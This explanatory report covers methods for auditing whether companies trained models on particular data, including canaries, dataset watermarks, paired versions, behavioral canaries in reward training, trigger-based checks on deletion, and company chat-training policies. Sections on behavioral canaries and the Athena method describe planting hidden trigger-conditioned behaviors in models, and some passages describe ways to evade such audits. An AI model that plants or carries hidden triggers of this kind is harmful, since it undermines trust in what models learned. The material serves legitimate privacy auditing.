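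In one experiment on an image classifier, with the limit on wrong reports set at 15%, about 14.5% of the reports were wrong. The guarantee requires the calibration items to be exchangeable with the suspect items that are not in the training data, meaning that swapping them would make no systematic difference. Auditors of commercial models don't have such a set. If the calibration texts are newer than the suspect ones, the method can produce many false accusations while appearing to keep them below 5%.

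*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method meant to correct for the shift directly. The method uses the available non-members to model how a membership score depends on an item's content, then predicts the scores that non-members resembling the training data would have had. To estimate the error in these predictions, it uses only the non-members, predicting the scores of those most like the training data from the scores of those least like it. It then subtracts the estimated error from the result.

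The result is a lower limit on how much a model reveals about its training data. It is zero if the test finds no difference between members and non-members, and rises as the two groups become easier to tell apart. For an image classifier, matched non-members gave 0.76. Using images with strongly altered brightness as non-members inflated the result to 1.51, which one version of the correction reduced to 0.42. Another test used a language model trained further on papers from February 2023. With papers from February 2026 as non-members, the correction gave 1.37 to 1.39, close to the 1.49 from matched papers.

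These are good results for a three-year gap, but the method assumes that content affects the scores of both groups of non-members in the same way. It also assumes that the real prediction error is no worse than the errors in practice, which Yang and colleagues call a strong assumption that may be hard to verify. Finally, the method requires a set of known members. It can therefore measure how much a model leaks about data that the company admits using, but someone who suspects a company of training on their letters does not have such a set.

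## Can marks planted in advance make a training test sound?

Membership tests on ordinary letters and books have no valid comparison group, because nobody chose those texts at random. An owner can create one by adding random content to a text before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher could have drawn any of a billion numbers, so a model that has not trained on the article would favor the chosen number only by chance. If the article contains 456-844-200, and the model assigns that number a higher probability than almost all the others, this is strong evidence that the company trained the model on the article.

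### The rank test

The number in this example is a canary, a randomly chosen item that an owner puts into data to test later whether a model trained on that data. The auditor calculates the model's loss on the canary and on the marks that the owner could have drawn instead. The canary's rank is the number of marks, itself included, with a loss no higher than its own. The auditor reports that the model trained on the data if the rank is at most *k*, a number chosen beforehand.

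If there are *N* possible marks, the false positive rate of this test is at most *k*/*N*. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any model that the company might have trained without the canary, and rank all *N* marks by that model's loss. At most *k* of them can have a rank of *k* or better.
2. The owner drew the canary uniformly at random, and the draw had no effect on this model. Each of the *N* marks was therefore equally likely to be the canary, so the chance that the canary has a rank of *k* or better is at most *k*/*N*.
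3. This limit is the same for every model that the company might have trained without the canary, so it also holds on average over all of them.

In symbols, with the sums running over all such models *f*,

Pr[rank ≤ *k*] = Σ Pr[*f*] × Pr[rank under *f* ≤ *k*] ≤ Σ Pr[*f*] × *k*/*N* = *k*/*N*

The auditor doesn't have to train a second model or know anything about the rest of the training data. A model may favor some number for reasons unrelated to the article, but this misleads the auditor only if the draw happened to pick that number.

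Suppose a canary ranks 3rd of 1,000. A model trained without it would rank it that high at most 0.3% of the time. If there are a billion possible marks, the auditor can compare the canary with 999 others drawn the same way, and the same limit applies.

Several canaries give much stronger evidence than one. If an owner plants ten independently drawn canaries, the probability that all ten rank in the top tenth of their own sets without training is at most (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The probability that at least seven do so without training is about nine in a million.

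The proof relies on two conditions. First, the owner must draw the mark uniformly at random. An editor who makes up a "random" number may write something like 123-454-321, which a model could easily predict without having trained on the article. Second, the choice of mark must not affect anything else in the training data. The name Harry Potter would fail this condition even if Rowling had drawn it at random from a list, because many other pages now mention it. A random string hidden in a web page's code is safer, since readers never see it and have no reason to repeat it.

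Even a hidden string can spread if another website copies the whole page, including its code, so the test cannot show where the company got the string.

Before testing any model, the owner should also give someone trustworthy a record of the possible marks and the draw. Otherwise, the company could object that the owner chose the alternatives afterwards to make the canary stand out.

### Repeated passages and strings

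The proof limits false accusations, but it does not establish how often the test will detect real training. The detection rate depends on how well the model memorizes the mark.

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried something similar with books. They had a language model write random passages, inserted one passage repeatedly into each book, and added the books to the training data of a new model with 1.3 billion weights. They then compared the planted passages with others that they had generated in the same way but left out. These are the AUROCs for their best score, which divides the model's loss by that of another model:

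| Length of the passage | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words or word pieces | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result, 0.748, is weak for a single trap. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a test with a 5% false positive rate would detect only about 24% of such traps. An author with ten books and a different trap in each could average the ten scores, which would raise the chance of detection to about 91%. But each book would have to repeat its odd passage 1,000 times, and the model went through the books twice.

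Less predictable passages worked better. For the longest traps, repeated 1,000 times, the AUROC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Meeus and colleagues did not use a rank test or limit the false positive rate, but an owner could easily do both by generating 999 more passages in the same way as the trap.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, based their method on such a test. An owner adds the same random string to many documents, then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. In their experiments with small models, marking more documents helped up to about 200 and made little difference after that. Longer strings also helped, because the loss is averaged over the string. The average varies less between long random strings, so the planted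 one stands out more.

Wei and colleagues tested whether this would work on a large model by using random-looking strings already in the training data of BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. The strings were hashes, sequences of digits and letters that a program computes from a file and that sometimes appear in programmers' posts. BLOOM's loss on hashes that occurred at least about 90 times was reliably more than two standard deviations below its average loss on random strings. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times, but BLOOM's loss on it was more than ten standard deviations below that average. The 32-character hashes needed more than 100 occurrences to give a strong signal.

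Two long hashes gave weak results even though they occurred many times. Most of the occurrences were in the same document, so they appeared in fewer separate training steps. An owner should therefore spread a mark over many pages rather than repeat it on one.

BLOOM needed far fewer copies than the model that Meeus and colleagues used, probably because it has about 135 times as many weights and trained on about an eighth as much text. Wei and colleagues found in smaller experiments that marks get weaker as the training data grows and stronger as the model grows. Today's commercial models are large and train on enormous amounts of text, so neither 90 nor 1,000 copies reliably indicates how many they would need.

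### Publishing one of two versions

An owner with many items can avoid repeating anything. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) make two slightly different versions of each item, publish one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other secret. For a text, the versions can be two paraphrases. The auditor later uses a membership score to check which version of each pair looks more like training data. If the company did not train on the published versions, each has a one in two chance of looking more like training data than its secret counterpart, however poor the score is.

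A small preference becomes convincing over many pairs. If the published version wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the p-value is about 0.18, but with 550 wins in 1,000 it falls to about 0.0009. Huang and colleagues also let the auditor check pairs one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Stopping early usually increases false positives, but their test accounts for this and keeps the false positive rate below a chosen limit, here 5%.

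They tried this on Meta's Llama 2. In each experiment, they trained the model further on about 10,000 sentences, 1,000 of them marked. After one pass through the data, the test detected training in 20 of 20 experiments on each of three collections of sentences. Before the extra training, it detected none in any experiment.

In these experiments, a tenth of the extra training data came from one owner, a far larger share than most owners would have in a commercial model's training data. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports that the method still detected training every time when only 1% of the data was marked. With 0.1% marked, it succeeded 20% of the time if the model gave a score for every possible answer. If the model gave only its top answer, the method succeeded 5% of the time, which a test with a 5% false positive rate could do by chance.

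An owner can get more evidence from each item by making more versions of it. *RepoMark* (2025) does this for computer code, which a program can rewrite in many ways without changing how the code behaves. It publishes one version of each file at random, ranks that version among the others by the model's loss, and adds up the ranks. In a project with five files, the published version would rank first for every file by chance 1 time in 32 with two versions of each file, and 1 time in 100,000 with ten.

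Some newer methods replace the draw with a comparison that looks similar. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses a t-test to compare the average log probabilities a model gives to planted phrases and to matched control phrases. The test can be sound only if the owner randomly chose which phrases to plant and which to keep as controls. If someone wrote the controls afterwards to resemble the planted phrases, the company could blame any difference on the wording.

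### Watermarks that pass into a model

All of these tests on language models need log probabilities. An auditor who sees only a chatbot's words can look for a different kind of mark, the watermark that some companies add to text their language models write. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous two words or word pieces determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the model slightly favors green words when choosing the next one. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

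Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of that text's preference for green words. To test for it, the auditor prompts the suspect model and counts the green words in its answers. If the model wasn't trained on the watermarked text, about 25% of the words should be green, because the key is random. If 2,700 of 10,000 words are green, rather than the expected 2,500, the p-value is about two in a million.

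The researchers had one Llama model write 100,000 questions and answers, and trained another on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary ones. When they could see the second model's probabilities, they got p-values below 10⁻⁵ with 5% of the training data watermarked. When they could see only its answers, they needed about 10% watermarked data and roughly 10,000 queries. If the auditor had kept the watermarked texts and could prompt the model with the same questions, 1% was enough.

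This test can produce false positives if the auditor's prompts contain watermarked text. The model may repeat phrases from the prompt, and the auditor then counts green words that came from the prompt itself. In one check on a model that had never trained on watermarked text, this mistake produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Counting each combination of words only once, and ignoring combinations that appear in the prompt, raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

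The method suits an AI company that suspects a rival of training on its chatbot's answers. A person could also use a watermarking model to rewrite documents before releasing them, but few people would want their letters rewritten. For code, *DuCodeMark* (2026) reports strong results, with most p-values below 10⁻⁵ on models trained on its marked datasets.

### The order of a dataset

Some collections contain a random choice already. If the owner shuffles a list of exam questions before publishing it, every other order was equally likely. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to new shuffles of the same questions. The p-value is

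*p* = (number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. To get smaller values without billions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the list into 50 pieces, shuffle within each piece, and use a t-test to check whether, across the pieces, the published order scores higher than the average shuffle.

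Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled test sets, most of them with about 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared in the training data at least ten times, and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

The guarantee fails if nobody shuffled the list. A list that keeps similar questions together is easier to predict than a shuffled one, even for a model that has not trained on it. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a popular test of knowledge. Their method flagged those parts even for models that could not have trained on them, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

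This casts doubt on a result in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the method to multilingual test sets. It reported signs of training, at a threshold of 0.001, for all but one of the 7-billion-weight models it tested. One of the flagged sets, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If its published order keeps those questions together, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it.

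### How the methods compare

| Method | What the owner plants | What the auditor must see | Amount needed | Best evidence of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright trap | An odd passage, repeated in a book | Log probabilities | About 1,000 copies | AUROC of 0.748 for one trap |
| Data watermark | A random string in many documents | Log probabilities | About 90 copies in BLOOM | Reliable detection of hashes that were already in the data |
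| Paired versions | One of two versions of each item | Log probabilities, for language models | 1,000 items, each used once | 20 of 20 models after extra training |
| Watermarked text | A slight preference for certain words | Text alone | About 10% of the extra training data | p-values below 10⁻⁵ |
| Dataset order | A random order | Log probabilities | About 4 copies of the list | All 7 lists with 10 or more copies |

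The paired versions and watermarked text would be less powerful for most owners than they look, because researchers tested them on language models in fine-tuning. This is a short extra round of training on a small dataset, where each item has much more influence than in the main training run. The results for traps, hashes and dataset order come from main training runs, though Meeus, Oren and their colleagues trained only small models. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' documents could be easier to catch than one that adds the same documents to trillions of words from the web.

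### What it costs to plant a mark

The owner has to plant the mark before the company collects the data, so none of these methods helps someone who suspects that a company has already trained on their old letters. An owner can still add a mark today to test future models, and an auditor can put canaries in private chats as well as on public pages.

Marks that a model remembers easily are often easy to remove from its training data. Companies routinely delete duplicates from this data. Meeus and colleagues point out that most companies compare whole documents, which leaves a repeated passage in place, but a company that also removed repeated passages would delete the mark. To avoid this, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) plants many slightly different copies of a passage instead of exact ones. Models can learn a text from altered copies, so this may preserve much of the effect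 of exact repetition.

Random strings are also conspicuous, so Wei and colleagues tried replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. The text looks the same to a reader, but the model receives different characters. The test detected the strongest version about as easily as a random string of 20 characters. However, a company can convert the lookalikes back, and the marks weaken one another if many owners use them. The lookalikes could also prevent readers from finding words when they search the text.

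In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) hide the mark in plausible passages about an invented thing and its characteristics. A filter is less likely to recognize these passages as a mark, and an auditor could test for them by asking a chatbot about the invented thing, without needing log probabilities. To keep the exact guarantee, the owner would have to draw each characteristic from a list. Readers might also believe the invented facts and repeat them elsewhere, which would violate the condition that the mark must not affect other training data.

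How much a mark spoils the text depends on where it goes. A website can hide a passage from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler still collected a passage they had hidden this way. A printed novel cannot hide 1,000 copies of a strange paragraph. Paraphrasing changes every sentence a little, which may be fine for product descriptions but not for poems or contracts. Watermarking seems to do less harm to machine-written text. *TextSeal* (2026) compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 6,000 questions in several languages and found no meaningful difference in quality.

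### When the test finds nothing

A canary with an ordinary rank does not show that the company left the document out of training. The company may have trained on the document after a filter removed the mark, or the mark may have appeared too few times for the model to memorize it. Oren and colleagues included three test sets only once in a model's training data, and their test detected none of them.

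Later training can also weaken the trace. Sander and colleagues trained a model on data that was 10% watermarked, then trained it again on text written by people. The typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still overwhelming evidence, but a weaker mark might have disappeared. Commercial chatbots go through several rounds of training after the first, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether their marks would survive them.

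A company may also try to defeat the test. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that the countermeasures that worked against their paired images also damaged the model. For example, adding noise during training cut detections from 20 of 20 to one or two when the auditor did not know the images' correct labels, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 74% to 64%. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) describes a later method, AcidWash, that cleans marked data before training. This makes detection less likely while avoiding much of the damage to the model.

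A negative result means more if the auditor knows how often the test would have detected real training. Oren and colleagues applied their test to several public models and found little sign of training on eight well-known test sets. Because the same test had worked on their own model, they concluded that the public models had probably not been trained on most of the sets more than two to ten times. But their own model was trained on only about 20 billion words and word pieces, so it might take more copies of a test set to leave an equally clear trace in the public models.

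## Can an audit detect training on private chats and documents?

Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless the user objects, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). An audit can therefore expose a broken promise only if the company had agreed to leave the chats in question out. These were the main rules at three companies between August and November 2026:

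| Data | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in a personal account | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Trains on them while the Keep Activity setting is on, the default for adults | Trains on them if the user allows it |
| Chats after an opt-out | No training, with exceptions | No training, with exceptions | No training, with exceptions |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training | No training | No training to improve Claude |
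| Business accounts | No training by default | No training without permission | No training by default |

The rules for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic introduced its rule in August 2025 and presented it as a choice (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Mireshghallah and Li call it an opt-out because Anthropic planned to train on the chats of users who had not declined by 28 September 2025.

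Users give up much of this protection when they rate an answer. If they click thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI and Anthropic can train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out. Anthropic applies this exception to business customers too, though their administrators can disable the rating buttons. When a user who has turned off Keep Activity sends feedback to Google, the company receives the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps.

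Other exceptions are narrower. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, one of its programs for more sensitive work, whatever the user's setting. Anthropic may use conversations that trigger a safety review to train models that help enforce its rules. Google may turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses.

Companies can apply different rules to documents than to chats. Anthropic excludes from training the raw content of files that Claude reads through a connector, such as one to Google Drive, but not text that someone copies from those files into the conversation. In its Workspace privacy hub, Google promises business customers that it will not use their documents to train generative models outside their organization without permission.

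Before sending the first message, an auditor should save a dated copy of the terms, because they change quickly. In 2025, Mireshghallah and Li reported that Google did not use the prompts of some paying subscribers to improve its products. By 8 November 2026, Google's help pages no longer distinguished paid from free plans, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Google also announced that it would train on search history, and users who refused lost that history. On 30 November it announced a separate setting for training, as Smalley reported in *Google to stop blocking search history* (2026).

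### Why private data leaves a fainter trace

Private text is in one way easier to test than public text. If an auditor types a random code into their own chat with a chatbot, the code won't appear on any website, so a model that has learned it almost certainly got it from the chatbot company's data.

But a model is less likely to learn the code, because a private chat may appear in the training data only once. Only one company holds the chat, so the auditor also can't look for a clearer trace in another company's models.

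The company may also use chats for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Suppose someone uploads a contract, asks about the notice period and clicks thumbs up on the answer. The company can use many such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly. This process never requires the chatbot to predict the contract's wording, so the chatbot may change its style without memorizing any of the text.

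*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether ordinary canaries, which are random strings placed in documents, work when the documents are used in reinforcement learning. A test based on the log probabilities of the strings had an AUROC of 0.537. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected 10% of the models trained on the documents, the same as guessing.

### A canary made of behavior

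Chen and colleagues, who work at Google, therefore planted a habit instead of a text. Their test has five steps:

1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, such as "Protocol Marker" followed by a random code.
2. The auditor asks a question about each document and adds an instruction: if the document contains the marker, put a certain odd sequence near the start of the answer. The best sequences were meaningless signatures such as "ZXYPRKLMQST".
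3. The auditor rates the answers, slightly favoring those that include the signature when the marker is present.
4. If the company trains on the documents along with the questions, answers and ratings, the reward model may learn to prefer the signature when it finds the marker. The chatbot may then pick up some of this preference.
5. The auditor later gives the chatbot new documents, with and without the marker, and no longer asks for the signature. The auditor compares the log probability of the signature in the two cases.

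The test score is the average, over many documents, of

log *p*(signature | document with marker) − log *p*(signature | same document without marker)

In the experiments, a program supplied the ratings. It approved an answer with a probability of 40% or 60%, depending on the answer's quality, and shifted that probability only slightly for the signature. It also kept the average ratings for marked and unmarked documents close together so that the chatbot would not learn that marked documents bring higher rewards.

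Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks. Half learned from questions, answers and ratings alone, and the other half also learned from the documents. The auditor's marked examples made up 1% of the data.

| Task | AUROC | Power at 10% false positives | 90% confidence interval for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 0.756 | 67% | 33–77% |
| Summarizing meetings | 0.762 | 60% | 43–71% |

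When the researchers planted no canaries, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, the level expected from chance. The canaries did not visibly harm the models' performance on either task.

The marker's effect is real but tiny. On the question-answering task, it raised the signature's log probability by about 0.08, making the signature about 8% more likely. The reward model's scores favored the signature much more strongly, but reinforcement learning passes on only part of such a preference, probably because it also penalizes a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

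An auditor who could see only text would be very unlikely to notice this. Suppose the signature appears in one answer in 1,000 without the marker, which is a high rate for 11 meaningless letters. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% increase, the auditor would need nearly two million answers with the marker and as many without it. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google have offered log probabilities through their APIs, but that availability varies by model and that companies may withdraw access.

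### Which promise does the test cover?

The innocent models in this study also trained on the auditor's conversations, but without the documents. This would keep a promise to exclude documents from training, but many promises are broader. If a user has opted out of training at OpenAI, or a business has never opted in, training on the question and answer alone would break the promise. The study did not measure how well behavioral canaries detect that kind of training.

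A more awkward problem is that the auditor has to rate the answers. In ChatGPT, clicking the thumbs up button would trigger OpenAI's exception for feedback. The auditor could show approval in another way, such as thanking the chatbot for answers that contain the signature, but nobody knows whether a company would turn this into a reward.

Anthropic's rule on connectors is a better target because it excludes the raw content of connected files from training even when the user rates an answer. An auditor could put the marker in a Google Drive file and rate Claude's answers freely. However, the instruction in the second step contains the marker, and Anthropic may train on the instruction. The auditor would have to word the instruction so that the marker stays out of the conversation, and would still need a way to get log probabilities.

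Limiting the false positive rate is also difficult. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using 50 models that they knew had not been trained on the marked data, but an auditor of ChatGPT has no such versions of ChatGPT. The auditor could instead choose the planted marker at random and compare it with other random markers that never left the auditor's notes. The rank test would then limit the false positive rate. This also works only if the planted marker stays out of any data that the company may use.

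### How many accusations would be right?

Chen and colleagues report a precision of 87% on the question-answering task, meaning that 87% of the models flagged by the test had in fact trained on the documents. But half of the models in the experiment had done so by design. Their paper also gives a formula for other cases:

precision = (power × *v*) / (power × *v* + false positive rate × (1 − *v*))

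where *v* is the share of audited models whose makers broke the promise. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models, and 50 of them trained on forbidden documents. With a power of 67%, the test catches about 34 of the 50. With a false positive rate of 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 innocent models. Only about 34 of the 129 accusations, or 26%, are right.

| Share of models that broke the promise | Share of accusations that are right |
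|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real AI companies. The power is also uncertain. If it were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the 26% would fall to about 15%.

Lowering the false positive rate would help most. Chen and colleagues found that power stayed about the same when they lowered the false positive rate from 10% to 1%, because some models showed a strong effect and others none. If that holds, 78% of accusations would be right even if only 5% of models were trained on the forbidden data. But 50 models trained without that data are too few to establish a rate of 1%. Even if none of them crossed the threshold for an accusation, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, and then only about 37% of accusations would be right.

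An auditor could also plant new markers and repeat the test on the company's next model. If the two tests make errors independently, accusing a company only when both are positive would raise the share of correct accusations from 26% to about 70%, but would catch only 45% of companies that broke the promise both times.

### What it takes to mark 1% of the data

In the experiments, the signal weakened when the auditor's examples made up 0.5% of the data and disappeared at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues argue that an auditor could supply 1% because reinforcement learning uses small datasets. They cite datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, for which the auditor would need roughly 300 and 1,400 marked examples.

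However, that many examples must end up in training, so an auditor may have to produce far more. Suppose a company picks 100,000 conversations at random from 100 million. If the auditor contributed 1,000, on average only one would be picked. To get 1,000 into the training data, the auditor would need about a million conversations, all with documents and ratings. The test is more realistic for a business whose own employees produce much of the data used to train a specialized model.

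Filtering could raise the number further. Chen and colleagues assume that the marked examples survive filtering, and suggest that human-like canaries would resist common filters. But the signatures that worked best look nothing like human writing. An engineer who found hundreds of answers starting with the same meaningless letters might well delete them as an attack on the model, since attackers plant hidden behaviors in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company also uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data in chats before training, and these might mistake a random code for a password or an account number.

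### Testing for one person's data

A user may care less about one document than about whether a company trained on any of their writing. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested for this after fine-tuning. Their test needs some of the user's writing, but not the particular texts that the company may have used. For *m* such texts, the score is

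(1/*m*) × Σ [log *p*(text | fine-tuned model) − log *p*(text | reference model)]

The reference model can be the same model before fine-tuning. A high score then means fine-tuning made the model better at predicting this person's writing.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on three collections and held back some of each user's texts for the test:

| Collection | Users | AUROC |
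|---|---|---|
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 senders | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites, each treated as a user | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 commenters | 0.56 |

The Enron employees were easiest to detect because each supplied a large share of the data and emails contain distinctive names, addresses and signatures. Even so, at a 5% false positive rate, the test found only 28% of the senders whose emails the model had trained on. At a 1% rate, it found 4%.

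A repeated phrase makes a person easier to detect. When Kandpal and colleagues added the same phrase of ten words or word pieces to all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. An auditor could end every message with a randomly chosen phrase and compare it with unused phrases. Detection also depends on how many documents each user contributes. In the news collection, the AUROC for users with an added phrase was 0.77 when each contributed 100 documents and close to 0.5 when each contributed five.

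The test can also produce false positives. If a company fine-tunes a model on one employee's emails, the model may get better at predicting a close colleague's emails about the same projects, even though it never trained on them. Outsiders also rarely have access to the model from before fine-tuning, and comparing a chatbot with its previous version is a poor substitute because the company may have changed much else between the two.

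### Checking that a company removed deleted data

Opting out of training does not usually undo earlier training. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations after a user opts out. But privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have companies delete their data, and researchers have tried to test whether a company has also removed that data's influence from a model.

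*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes how users can check whether a company has removed their data's influence from a classifier, a model that sorts images or texts into categories. A user adds a secret trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some of their images and gives all of those images the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to give that label whenever it finds the trigger. After asking the company to delete the data, the user tests the model on new images with the trigger. If the model still gives the wrong label much more often than chance would explain, the company has probably not removed the data's influence.

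Suppose the trigger works 80% of the time before deletion and 10% of the time in a model that never had the data. The user tries it 30 times and accuses the company if it works at least 12 times. False accusations and missed violations would then each occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Sommer and colleagues achieved error rates below 0.001 with 30 queries when users had marked half of their samples. The user should confirm that the trigger works before requesting deletion, because otherwise its failure afterwards would not be evidence that the data was deleted.

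The user chose the labels that these classifiers trained on, which someone chatting with a chatbot such as Claude cannot do. The test also covers only the model, so a company could pass it while keeping a copy of the data on a server.

Other tests need no trigger, but they can give wrong answers if the comparison is poorly chosen. *EMA* (Huang, Li and Li, 2021) applied an earlier test to five groups of chest X-rays that were still in a model's training data. The test classified all five as removed, so it would have cleared a company that kept everything. The paper's own method, which combines several membership scores, classified all five correctly. But it assumes that the model retains the data unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, so an inconclusive result counts against the company. This makes the method unsuitable for accusations.

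A dishonest company has an advantage in all such tests, because the deletion request reveals which data the user might check. The company could train the model to ignore the trigger but keep whatever else the model had learned from that user's data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed two ways for a company to pass deletion tests while retaining information from the data it was asked to delete. Sommer and colleagues had found that their triggers still worked against several existing defenses, but those were not designed to defeat deletion tests.

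### The LinkedIn messages

In 2025, De La Torre sued LinkedIn on behalf of LinkedIn Premium customers, accusing the company of sharing their private messages for AI training. The complaint said the messages contained "incredibly sensitive and potentially life-altering information" about matters such as jobs and pay, as ITPro reported in *LinkedIn faces lawsuit amid claims it shared users' private messages*.

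According to Stempel (2025), the complaint relied on changes LinkedIn had made to its privacy policy the previous September. It also noted that a new setting to stop data sharing would not affect past training. These were reasons for suspicion, but they did not show that any message had reached a model. De La Torre's lawyer accepted LinkedIn's evidence but still said that the company's late disclosures had left customers "rightly concerned and confused". De La Torre dropped the case without prejudice, so the same claim could return to court.

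Planted canaries could have given the plaintiffs their own evidence. Before the policy change, testers could have opened pairs of Premium accounts and sent messages between them containing randomly drawn codes, keeping other codes unsent for comparison. The testers would control both accounts, so no outside recipient could paste the messages into a chatbot or post them online. If a third party's model later ranked the sent codes far above the unsent ones, LinkedIn would have struggled to attribute the difference to chance or a public copy.

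The testers would have had to repeat each code in many messages, guess which models to test, and find a way to get their log probabilities. A negative result would not have cleared LinkedIn, since a third party could have received the messages without training on them. LinkedIn's own evidence was far more useful for that purpose.

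## When do these tests miss real use, and what access would close the gap?

One sound experiment that finds a difference is enough to show that a system used forbidden data. But an experiment covers only a few inputs, on a few accounts, for a few days or weeks, so finding no difference can put an upper limit on how common or how large the use is, but can't rule it out.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor plants links in 300 private documents, each in a different account, and nobody visits any of them. If the company opened the links in a share *p* of all such documents, the chance of 300 misses in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

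*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the company opens links in fewer than about 1% of documents. For *n* trials without a hit, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

| Trials without a hit | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
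| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 1% of users is a million people on a service with 100 million users. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent and the auditor chose the accounts at random from the users the promise covers. For example, 300 ads from ten accounts are closer to ten independent trials than to 300.

The rule also assumes that the test detects every use. When Google planted invented searches, only about 8% of them turned up in Bing. If planted links were no more reliable than that, the company could have read about 12% of the documents without visiting any of 300 links.

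When comparing two groups, the auditor can report a confidence interval instead. The proposed test of ChatGPT's personalization switch has 376 accounts in each group. If eight accounts in each group saw a dog ad, the best estimate of the effect would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +2 percentage points. Old chats could still be doubling the rate of dog ads, from 2% to 4%. The interval is much more informative than "we found no evidence of use," though that would also be true.

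### Why a test can miss real use

Some effects are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. For example, an auditor who saw only text would need millions of answers to detect the behavioral canaries.

Other uses take time to appear. In the 2018 experiment on Facebook, advertisers could not target a phone number given for two-factor authentication until 22 days had passed, so a two-week test would have missed this use.

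The use of pooled data is even harder to detect. Suppose a social network counts the words in everybody's private messages, notices that people are talking about camping, and shows more tent ads to all its users. Changing one person's messages would hardly alter the total, so the treatment and control accounts would both see the extra ads. An experiment on individual accounts would therefore miss the company's use of millions of private messages.

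An auditor can also miss real use by watching the wrong output. An insurer's chatbot might give everyone the same answers while the insurer uses what customers tell it about their health to set next year's premiums. A job site might use private messages to rank candidates for recruiters. The candidates would never see the ranking, so an auditor would need a recruiter's account to test for this.

Companies may use data only for some users or in some places. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area, so a test in Germany would have revealed little about its ads in the United States. If a company used private messages from a random 2% of accounts, an auditor with 20 treatment accounts would have a 67% chance of missing every affected account.

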